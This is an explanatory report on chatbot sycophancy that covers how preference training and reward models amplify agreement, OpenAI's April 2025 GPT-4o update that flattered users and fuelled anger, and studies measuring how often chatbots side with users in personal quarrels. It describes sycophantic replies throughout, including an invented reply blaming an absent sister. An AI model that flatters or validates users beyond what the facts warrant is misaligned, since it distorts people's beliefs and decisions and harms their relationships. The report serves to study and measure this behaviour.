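# Harms from a chatbot's ordinary conversational style

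## Default conversational style and how chatbots are tested for safety

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer messages in ordinary language. Almost a billion people were using AI systems of this kind by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. People use them for code, essays and spreadsheets, and to talk about their marriages, bosses and families. In those conversations a chatbot usually sounds warm, sympathetic and encouraging. Researchers disagree about whether this everyday manner harms people when nothing has malfunctioned and no rule has been broken.

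In an invented exchange, a woman tells a chatbot that her sister backed out of hosting their father's seventieth birthday party a week beforehand, left her to find a venue, and then complained about the venue. The chatbot replies that her anger is completely valid and that her sister was selfish, and it offers to draft a message telling the sister so.

The exchange is made up, but the people who build chatbots know the pattern. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes conversations in which the chatbot agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account.

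No content rule forbids such a reply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public rulebook for the models behind ChatGPT, prohibits hateful content about protected groups, praise for violent extremism, help with crimes and the disclosure of private information. The reply about the sister does none of these things. In a fairly similar example from OpenAI, a user hates a slow-typing coworker, and the reply marked as compliant begins by calling the situation frustrating. Unlike "frustrating", which describes the user's situation, "selfish" judges somebody who is not there to answer.

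OpenAI does have a norm that covers the difference, which is to avoid sycophancy. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists it as a default, which users and developers can switch off, rather than a hard rule, which they can't. A strict reader could therefore fault the reply for its style but could not call it banned content.

Suppose the woman comes back a hundred times in a year to talk about her sister, her husband, a colleague, or a friend who forgot to call. She may just vent, feel better and call her sister on Sunday. Or she may grow a little surer each time that she is the reasonable one, and put off the call. Her sister, hearing nothing, turns cold. The woman then describes a colder sister to the chatbot, and its next sympathetic verdict looks better justified than the last. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of compounding, in which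 people who act on distorted beliefs may find themselves in situations that reflect the distortion.

The hundred replies could also go to a hundred different people. Each person's life might then change very little, and any harm would appear only as a slight shift in the average, such as a few people not apologizing when they otherwise would have.

### The vocabulary

Default style is how a chatbot talks when no one has told it to talk otherwise and nothing has malfunctioned. A chatbot is no longer using its default style when a user asks it to be a brutal critic or a developer makes it play a flirtatious character. A rare failure is an uncommon, plainly unacceptable output, such as weapon instructions that someone extracts with a trick. Many cases fall between default style and rare failure. Anthropic uses a severity scale that runs from giving accurate information, through validating questionable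 beliefs, to confirming delusions. The sister reply belongs somewhere in the lower middle of that scale.

Validation means telling users that their feelings, views or actions are understandable or right. *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, by Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), draws on earlier work by the computer scientist Myra Cheng and colleagues to distinguish two kinds of validation. Emotional validation affirms what the user feels, as in "your anger is valid". Moral endorsement takes the user's side in a conflict, whichever side it is, as in "your sister was selfish". A chatbot can move from one to the other within a sentence.

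Emotional mirroring is replying in the user's own emotional tone and framing. An indignant message gets an indignant reply. If the user describes an event as a betrayal, the reply discusses betrayal and never mentions that it might have been a mix-up over dates. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) calls such replies "supportive mirroring" and associates this with unqualified emotional alignment.

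Flattery is excessive praise, which people usually give for a purpose. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), drawing on research into human communication, defines it as overt and often strategic praise that appeals to someone's vanity to gain a benefit. Flattery is also distinct from agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes adopting a user's position from rating that position, or its author, highly. For example, a chatbot can call an essay brilliant while disputing its thesis, or accept the thesis without praising the essay or its author.

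Sycophancy, the broadest of these terms, means agreeing with, affirming or flattering a user more than the facts or good judgement warrant. Anthropic describes it as telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or would really benefit them. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) trace the word to the ancient Greek *sukophantēs*, from "fig" and "to show", and point out that its older sense assumes a person who is insincere for gain. When applied to a chatbot, the term describes the reply and doesn't require assuming insincerity or a motive.

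### Warranted support and unwarranted agreement

When a question has a right answer, sycophantic agreement is easy to distinguish from correct agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who claims that 18 − 12 = 5. Call the user's claim *c*, the model's answer *y* and the true answer *y\**. Sycophantic agreement occurs when *y* = *c* but *c* ≠ *y\**, so a model that answers 5 has failed. If the user had said 6, agreeing would have been correct. The definition also assumes that the model would have answered differently without the user's claim, which rules out mistakes by a model that cannot subtract.

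Nobody can write down *y\** for the sister. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a rule that does without it. They call a reply sycophantic only when three conditions hold together:

1. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, an assumption or a picture of themselves.
2. The reply shifts toward that cue.
3. The shift costs the reply some of its integrity as a judgement. It might leave a shaky premise unexamined, drop a needed caveat or omit a relevant alternative.

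Warmth alone does not meet the third condition, and neither does agreement.

The birthday reply meets all three. The woman presents herself as the wronged party, and the chatbot accepts this and blames the sister without noting that it has heard only one side. An equally warm and supportive reply could say that losing a host a week before the party would upset most people, and then ask whether the sister gave a reason. Li and colleagues give a similar pair of replies from academic life. A user says that an adviser is overreacting and that the introduction to a paper is clear enough for a top conference. One reply credits the draft's strengths and suggests checking it against likely objections from reviewers. The other agrees that the adviser is probably too cautious and sees little need for revision. Only the second reply is sycophantic under their rule.

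A chatbot can be right to take the user's side. If the woman had written that her sister had emptied their father's bank account, it would be good judgement to agree plainly that this was wrong.

The rule is a proposal, which Li and colleagues have tried on 48 items, and other researchers define sycophancy differently. Some tie it to factual error, because errors are easier to check. By that standard the birthday reply is not sycophantic, since it contains no checkable falsehood. Others count user-pleasing behaviour whether or not it damages anyone's reasoning, and they might flag even the gentler reply for its sympathy. Still others want a separate standard for each setting, such as emotional support or education. Estimates of how common sycophancy is therefore depend heavily on the definition used. Rehani and colleagues also raise the possibility that the warmth people want from AI is what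 makes it sycophantic.

### How developers train a chatbot

Training begins with pre-training, in which developers collect a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust a model over weeks or months until it is good at predicting how text continues. The result, called a base model, has learned a lot about language and the world but has no consistent style. Given the message about the birthday party, it might continue with an advice columnist's answer, an angry letter from the sister, or more complaints about the venue.

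A chatbot's default conversational style comes from post-training. Developers typically show the model examples of good replies and train it to produce similar ones. Then they collect preference data, which record which of two or more responses people liked better. For example, a rater might choose between two replies to the woman's message, one that calls her sister selfish and one that asks what reason the sister gave.

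People cannot grade every practice reply a chatbot produces, so developers use the preference data to train a second model, called a reward model (or preference model), to predict which replies people would choose. It takes a message and a reply and returns a score. Equal scores predict that people would split evenly between two replies, and a wide gap predicts that nearly everyone would choose the higher-scoring one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the chatbot generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. These steps repeat many times.

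Suppose raters tend to pick the reply that takes the woman's side. The reward model will then give higher scores to side-taking, and the chatbot will do more of it, including in conversations unlike any the raters saw. If raters tend to prefer the reply that asks about the sister's reason, the chatbot will take sides less often. Either outcome can occur without anyone intending it. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts how an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that the case became well known.

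A rater judges the reply immediately and never learns whether the sisters made up. As Sharma and colleagues note, most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, so a chatbot that scores well on them may still fail to serve its users' long-term interests.

Developers no longer train chatbots on human preferences alone. They also use artificial examples that they generate from written principles, and for mathematics and code they can reward answers that a computer checks. A computer can't check advice about a family quarrel in the same way, so a person, or a model imitating a person's opinion, has to judge whether the reply is good.

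### How developers test it before release

Much safety testing looks for content that a model should never produce. Testers assemble prompts that ask for such things as malware or help with a violent crime, run them through the model, and have people or another model mark each response. If the model refuses 990 prompts out of 1,000, it has a pass rate of 99 percent. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

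Testers also red-team the model, which means they act as adversaries and look for jailbreaks, or ways around its safety training. They might reword a forbidden request or break it into harmless-looking steps. Developers also test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give real help with a cyberattack.

There are sound reasons to test whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever reads them, so an examiner can judge the text alone. Refusals are also easy to count, which lets developers compare models. But *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child safety experts judge chatbots, contains the criticism that evaluation frameworks treat refusal as a proxy for safety. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) points out that abrupt refusals can themselves cause distress.

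None of these methods would flag the birthday conversation, which would also pass a content test. The woman asks for nothing forbidden and is not trying to trick anyone, and a refusal would be absurd.

In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that most evaluations miss two kinds of harm because they judge one response to one prompt. Longer evaluations tend to assume a malicious user. Harm can be what they call compositional, where each response looks benign but the repeated pattern has a worrying cumulative effect. It can also be emergent, meaning that the behaviour appears only after several turns.

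### The two claims

That argument contains two claims that need separate evidence. The harm claim is that chatbots' default style does damage that accumulates, either in one person over many conversations or in small amounts across a population. The testing claim is that safety evaluations give this damage too little weight because they concentrate on rare, severe failures. The testing claim depends on the harm claim, but the harm claim doesn't prove it. The damage could be real and still so small, compared with one successful biological weapon attack, that developers are right to concentrate on severe failures.

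Evidence that a chatbot's conversational style harms people has to come from changes in those people. An alarming transcript is not enough. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that classifying a response as friendly does not reveal whether it fostered an unhealthy dependence. They want researchers to measure beliefs, decisions, moods and dependence, and to tie any change to what the model did. The cleanest design would randomly assign people to a default chatbot or a less agreeable one, follow them for weeks, and check whether the difference between the groups grows with use. Random assignment matters because people who are already lonely or quarrelling with others may turn to chatbots more. Heavy users would then look worse off in a survey even if the chatbot had done nothing to them.

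It matters as much what the woman would have done without the chatbot. She might have phoned a friend, who might also have called the sister selfish, or she might have brooded alone. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

The harm claim would be weaker if trials large enough to detect a modest effect found none, if the effects faded within days, or if benefits such as relief from distress outweighed the losses. A single small trial with a null result would be only weak evidence against it, because the claim is about small effects, which such a trial could easily miss.

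The claim about testing would gain support if models that pass the usual tests measurably harmed people over long use, or if developers found a problem with style and released the model anyway. The crudest version of the claim, that nobody tests for such problems, is already false, because OpenAI lists sycophancy among the things it evaluates and Anthropic uses it as a metric. The dispute is about how much weight developers give these tests. Quick tests may also prove good enough. Ibrahim and colleagues note that once experiments have linked a behaviour to its effect on people, a static test for the behaviour can replace the slower human study.

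Chatbot companies hold much of the relevant evidence, if it exists. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) includes a list of questions for them. One is whether a company has assessed how excessive agreement, flattery and mirroring affect the general population, as distinct from children or people in crisis. Another is whether it has run controlled experiments comparing single sessions with prolonged use in which the chatbot retains a memory of the user.

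## How training on human approval produces agreeable chatbots

People who rate chatbot replies may reward a reply because it is correct or because it agrees with them. How sycophantic RLHF makes a chatbot depends on how much raters prefer agreement and how much training amplifies that preference.

### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from a preference dataset that Anthropic had published. (Mrinank Sharma, who led this work, later led *Who's in Charge?* as well.) They had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to what the user already believed. Each feature φ took the value +1, 0 or −1. A statistical model then estimated the weight α that raters had put on each feature:

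P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), a function that turns any number into a probability. If the two replies do not differ, the sum is zero and the probability is 50 percent.

Using these features, the statistical model correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to pick a reply that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. This was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. But the effect was small, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

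In a second experiment, the same researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared polished replies that agreed with the user to replies that corrected the mistake. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher in 45 percent of cases. Human raters also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so some of them were probably fooled by a good argument rather than swayed by the pleasure of being agreed with.

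The 2023 feature analysis did not separate agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues have since done so at Meta, in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used an AI grader, which matched human labels on about 92 percent of test items, to judge the claims in three preference datasets and rate how far each reply agreed with them. They then took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which raters preferred the less agreeable one. A positive number means raters leaned toward agreement.

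| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral or interpersonal claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | +10.6% | +14.5% | +14.7% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | +8.6% | +14.2% | +19.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5% | +4.1% | +3.3% | −2.3% |

The most common result in all three datasets was a tie. Much of the apparent preference for agreement is also a preference for replies that agree with users who are right, which nobody would want to train away. Both findings weaken the simple explanation that people like flattery and chatbots learn to supply it.

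The last two columns are less reassuring, because they cover cases like a quarrel with a sister. Chatbot Arena's voters favored agreement most strongly when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. Community Alignment's annotators, whose task was designed to bring out diverse values, leaned slightly against it. What a chatbot learns from human approval therefore depends a good deal on which people a developer asks, and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

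### How training enlarges a slight preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when a leaning among raters becomes a stronger leaning in the chatbot. They begin with the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption behind reward models. Every reply y has a reward r(y), and the probability that raters prefer y to another reply y′ depends only on the difference:

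P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′))

Suppose a user holds a false belief. Replies that agree with it have a reward of 1, and replies that correct it have a reward of 0.5. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The difference is 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so raters pick the agreeing reply about 62 times in 100.

Reinforcement learning then looks for a new policy π, meaning a set of probabilities for all the replies the chatbot might give. It starts from a base policy, which here means the chatbot as it was just before this stage. The new policy should earn high rewards without straying too far from the base, so training maximises

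average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. When β is large, the penalty for this movement is small, and training pushes the chatbot harder toward high reward.

This problem has an exact solution, which multiplies the old probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its reward:

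π(y) = π_base(y) × exp(βr(y)) / Z

Z is the average of exp(βr) over the base policy's replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Now let A equal 1 for a reply that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Theorem 1 of the paper gives the effect of training:

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the replies the base policy would give. If agreeing replies tend to have the larger factor, the covariance is positive and training makes agreement more common. If correcting replies do, agreement becomes rarer.

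Suppose the base policy agrees with the false belief 40 percent of the time, and β is 2. The factor is exp(2) ≈ 7.39 for agreeing replies and exp(1) ≈ 2.72 for correcting ones, so Z is 0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6 × 2.72 ≈ 4.59. For a yes-or-no trait like A, the covariance is the share that agrees times the share that doesn't times the difference between the factors, or 0.4 × 0.6 × 4.67 ≈ 1.12. Dividing this by Z gives an increase of 0.244, so agreement rises from 40 to about 64 percent.

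A 62-to-38 split among raters has therefore raised agreement by 24 percentage points. At β = 4, agreement would reach 83 percent. Swapping the two rewards while keeping β at 2 would lower it to about 20 percent. The result also depends on the base policy. If that policy agreed with the false belief only 2 percent of the time, the original rewards would raise agreement to only about 5 percent, because training would have little agreement to amplify.

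In practice the rewards come from raters, so Shapira and colleagues also define a measure of rater bias. For a given prompt, they take every pair in which one reply agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. They convert the probability p that raters prefer the agreeing reply into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and average over the pairs. In the example, every such pair has log-odds of 0.5, equal to the gap between the rewards. They prove that the bias equals the average reward gap whenever the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices. If the model fits imperfectly, a large enough bias still guarantees that agreeing replies have a higher average reward.

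Agreeing replies can win most comparisons and still become less common in training. If raters prefer nine in ten agreeing replies 60 percent of the time, but choose the tenth only 1 percent of the time because it is so fawning, agreeing replies still win more than half of all comparisons. Their average log-odds of winning, however, are about −0.09, so gentle training would make agreement slightly rarer. Under heavy training pressure, the average is no longer a reliable guide, because a few replies with very high rewards can largely determine whether agreement becomes more or less common.

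When raters favor a reply that agrees with something false, they may like it because it feels supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be worst where the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Chatbot Arena's high figure for invalid moral claims fits that conjecture, although the three datasets differ in many other ways. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stress during the work could push many raters' choices in the same direction, but they offer no data yet.

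Shapira and colleagues then tested three publicly available reward models on factual questions. In some prompts, the user offers a wrong guess, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenges the chatbot's first answer with "Are you sure?" The researchers generated 128 replies to each prompt, half under instructions to support the user's position and half under instructions to stick to the facts, and scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

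Researchers used a method called best-of-N, in which a chatbot writes several replies and the one with the highest score is kept. As the number of replies grew, the chosen reply was sycophantic more often on prompts where the average score favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts. The chatbot also gave in to mistaken users more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

So the mechanism works in practice as well as in theory, but on most prompts these reward models scored truthful replies higher. The paper acknowledges that the two sets of instructions may have changed the tone of the replies as well as their content, so some of the gap could be due to higher scores for encouraging language. The reward models were also small by commercial standards, with at most about 7 billion parameters. Results from a commercial model are mixed too. When Sharma and colleagues used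 Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies in 2023, chatbots became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. But during Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning, some forms of sycophancy increased, including feedback slanted toward what the user liked.

### Agreement that is there before the ratings

In the worked example, the chatbot already agreed 40 percent of the time before any reward was applied. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through the training of three open models and concludes that much of it is in place by the end of pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example replies. Later training on preferences often made little or no difference on most benchmarks. The training data also contained far more example replies than preference data, and the four most sycophantic datasets for every model were sets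 of example replies.

The evidence on whether pre-training alone produces sycophancy is less settled. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a 2023 study found sycophancy in models that had only been pre-trained, but an attempt to reproduce this on OpenAI's base models failed.

These findings are evidence that human ratings aren't the only cause of agreeableness in chatbots, though ratings may still contribute. Developers often take their example replies from existing chatbots, and if ratings made those chatbots agreeable, new ones may learn the habit from the examples. Sharma and colleagues (2023) also found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. If the preference model had strongly penalised sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have removed it, but the sycophancy remained.

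### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o episode mentioned earlier shows how a change to the reward can affect a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI rolled out the update in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

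OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. This update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

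A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is useful. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In terms of Theorem 1, the company had added a reward that varied with agreement and diluted one that worked against it.

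The update then passed its review. Automated tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but they were concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI also hadn't incorporated its research on emotional reliance and mirroring into those checks.

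The company gave its numbers more weight than its testers' unease and launched. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, after two days of watching how people used the model, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter statement that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

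OpenAI's early account of its own mistake includes no comparison between models trained with and without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed remains uncertain. OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of users made the problem worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested something similar by putting a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before a question. This raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

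The A/B result is harder to explain away. By the company's measures, users liked a model that it would withdraw within days. A developer cannot learn from such a brief test whether users would have kept liking it.

### What users approve of

Anthropic has data on the same tension from its own thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could leave a user with distorted beliefs or in which the user hands a moral judgement or personal decision over to the chatbot. For example, a chatbot might declare a partner "toxic" and script the break-up message. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, they compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in flagged conversations with the share overall.

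Conversations with moderate or severe potential had above-average approval in all three categories, as did those where users appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs with the chatbot's encouragement. Approval was well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's words or moral judgements in ways that seemed to go against their own values. Users often expressed regret in those conversations. People may rate a chatbot poorly over a text message they regret sending, but they don't realize a belief is false while they still hold it.

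The comparison can't show that users liked these conversations because of the potential for harm. Only some users give ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. But it does suggest that a developer who trained directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would reward some of this behaviour.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each, and the researchers used the preference model to select one reply from larger and larger batches. The share of disempowering replies among those selected barely changed as the batches grew, which suggests that the preference model neither penalised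 nor favoured them.

This result is better than one would expect from the raw thumbs data, but it is not a safeguard, because a reward that neither favours nor penalises a behaviour leaves it about as common as earlier training made it. The result also depends on an AI grader that sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference between them.

### Training for warmth

Developers can make a chatbot more agreeable without human ratings by training it to sound warmer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, did this with five models, ranging from Meta's Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies with more empathy, informality and validating language, while keeping the meaning and facts unchanged.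 They then trained the five models to imitate the rewritten replies.

The researchers tested each model on questions with checkable answers before and after training it to be warmer. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, from starting error rates of 4 to 35 percent. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above that average. The Oxford Internet Institute's plain-language summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives an example in which a warm model, asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, might say it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

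The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the chatbot. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. On two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, apart from a drop in general knowledge for the smallest model. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates, so a developer who ran only these checks would have seen little sign of the higher error rates.

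Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. Warmth is therefore a more likely cause of the warm models' errors than retraining itself, although the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

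Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and added a control that the Oxford study lacked, training models on the original replies with no change of tone. Those models got worse by about as much as the warm ones, or more. On the test of common falsehoods, for example, Llama-8b lost 9 points whether it was trained on the warm replies or the originals. Shi and colleagues blame the decline on the mismatch between chatty training conversations and exam-style questions.

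The two controls suggest different conclusions, but they were also run on different models. The cold training used models with 32 billion parameters or more, while at least two of Shi and colleagues' three models had 8 billion, and small models may be easier to damage. Running the no-change control on the larger models would help resolve the disagreement. One of Shi and colleagues' results is still evidence against uniform warmth. When they switched to training data that suited the tests, most of the losses disappeared, but scores for honesty under pressure fell by 9 to 23 points in the models that were warm about everything. Models that learned to fit their tone to the task lost less, and one improved.

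Nearly all these tests concern facts. Ibrahim and colleagues have only early evidence that warm models also wrongly affirm users more often when giving personal advice, as in the conversation about the sister.

### Written principles and AI judges

Human raters now supply only part of the reward. Already in 2023, the preference model for Claude 2 was trained on people's judgements of helpfulness and an AI's judgements of harmlessness. Developers can now use AI judges that score replies against a list of criteria, as well as examples based on written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Human feedback is still central, according to *Who's in Charge?*.

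Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for this shift, since a rule doesn't have to share the raters' bias. But Theorem 1 holds for any reward, whoever or whatever assigns it. If an AI judge gives agreeable replies higher scores, training on those scores will make a chatbot more agreeable in the same way.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus write scoring criteria for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria rewarded sycophancy anyway. The supportiveness criteria favoured replies that "validate their views" and marked down replies that challenged the user. The social harmony criteria favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

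For each of 20 values, the researchers then trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that applied these criteria, and separately trained it with criteria for the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained toward the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test cases, compared with 36.9 percent for the models trained toward the opposites and 37.9 percent under a neutral judge. The gap grew steadily during training, and for supportiveness alone it reached 6 percentage points.

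These effects are modest and come from a single small model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. With 20 values chosen at random, the criteria raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others.

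## How often chatbots side with users, and what one conversation does to judgement

A slight lean toward agreement in training could be too small to notice in a finished product. The best-known attempt to measure this lean in finished products is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). Myra Cheng and her colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, counted how often 11 chatbots approved of what users had done or planned to do. They then ran three experiments to test how such approval affects people.

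### How often chatbots approve

The 11 models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The other seven, from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, were open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered three sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Number | Human approval | Average approval by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice questions | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
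| Quarrels in which Reddit readers blamed the poster | 2,000 | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Statements about potentially harmful acts | 6,560 | not measured | 47% |

Each advice question came with a human answer. Professional advice columnists wrote 39 of these, and the rest were top-rated replies from Reddit. GPT-4o classified each reply as explicitly approving of the user's action, explicitly disapproving, implicitly approving, or none of these. The approval rate is the share of explicit approvals among all explicit approvals and disapprovals.

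The quarrels came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault. Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose top comment blamed the poster, and made each model decide whether or not the poster was at fault. One of these posters had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

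The human figure is zero because the researchers picked only posts whose writers had been blamed by readers. A coin toss would have cleared half of them, so 51 percent could reflect either poor judgement about quarrels or a habit of siding with the user. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) adds two checks that help separate these explanations. One counts how often a model blames posters whom readers had cleared, because a model that blamed everybody would otherwise get a perfect score. The other gives the model each side's account of the same conflict. A model that clears both narrators is probably siding with whoever is speaking, although in some quarrels nobody is at fault.

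The third set consists of sentences from another Reddit forum. One describes a plan to copy a former supervisor's signature onto a document, but most are milder. The study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), classifies about 5 percent of the sentences as illegality and 43 percent as relational harm, immaturity or rudeness. The models also differed widely on this set. Qwen's model approved 22 percent of the time, Claude 29 percent, GPT-5 57 percent and DeepSeek's model 71 percent.

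### What the 49 percent means

According to the abstract in *Science*, the chatbots affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* has a similar figure for the advice questions, 48 percent more than humans. Read literally, either figure means that if people approve 39 times in 100, chatbots approve about 58 times.

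The gap is much larger in the preprint's counts. People explicitly approved in 369 of the 943 answers that took a clear position, or 39.1 percent. GPT-4o did so in 577 of 632, or 91.3 percent. The 11 models ranged from 77 to 94 percent and averaged 87, which is 48 percentage points above the human rate and about 2.2 times as high. The figure of 49 is probably the average of the results for the three sets (48, 51 and 47), although only the advice questions have a measured human rate for comparison.

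These rates also leave out most of the replies. On the advice questions, GPT-4o labelled 68 percent of human replies and between 57 and 86 percent of each model's replies as neutral or only implicitly approving. The researchers excluded these replies because human annotators could not apply those labels reliably. Two annotators agreed on 49 percent of replies when they used all four labels, and on 84 percent when they only had to separate clear approval from clear disapproval.

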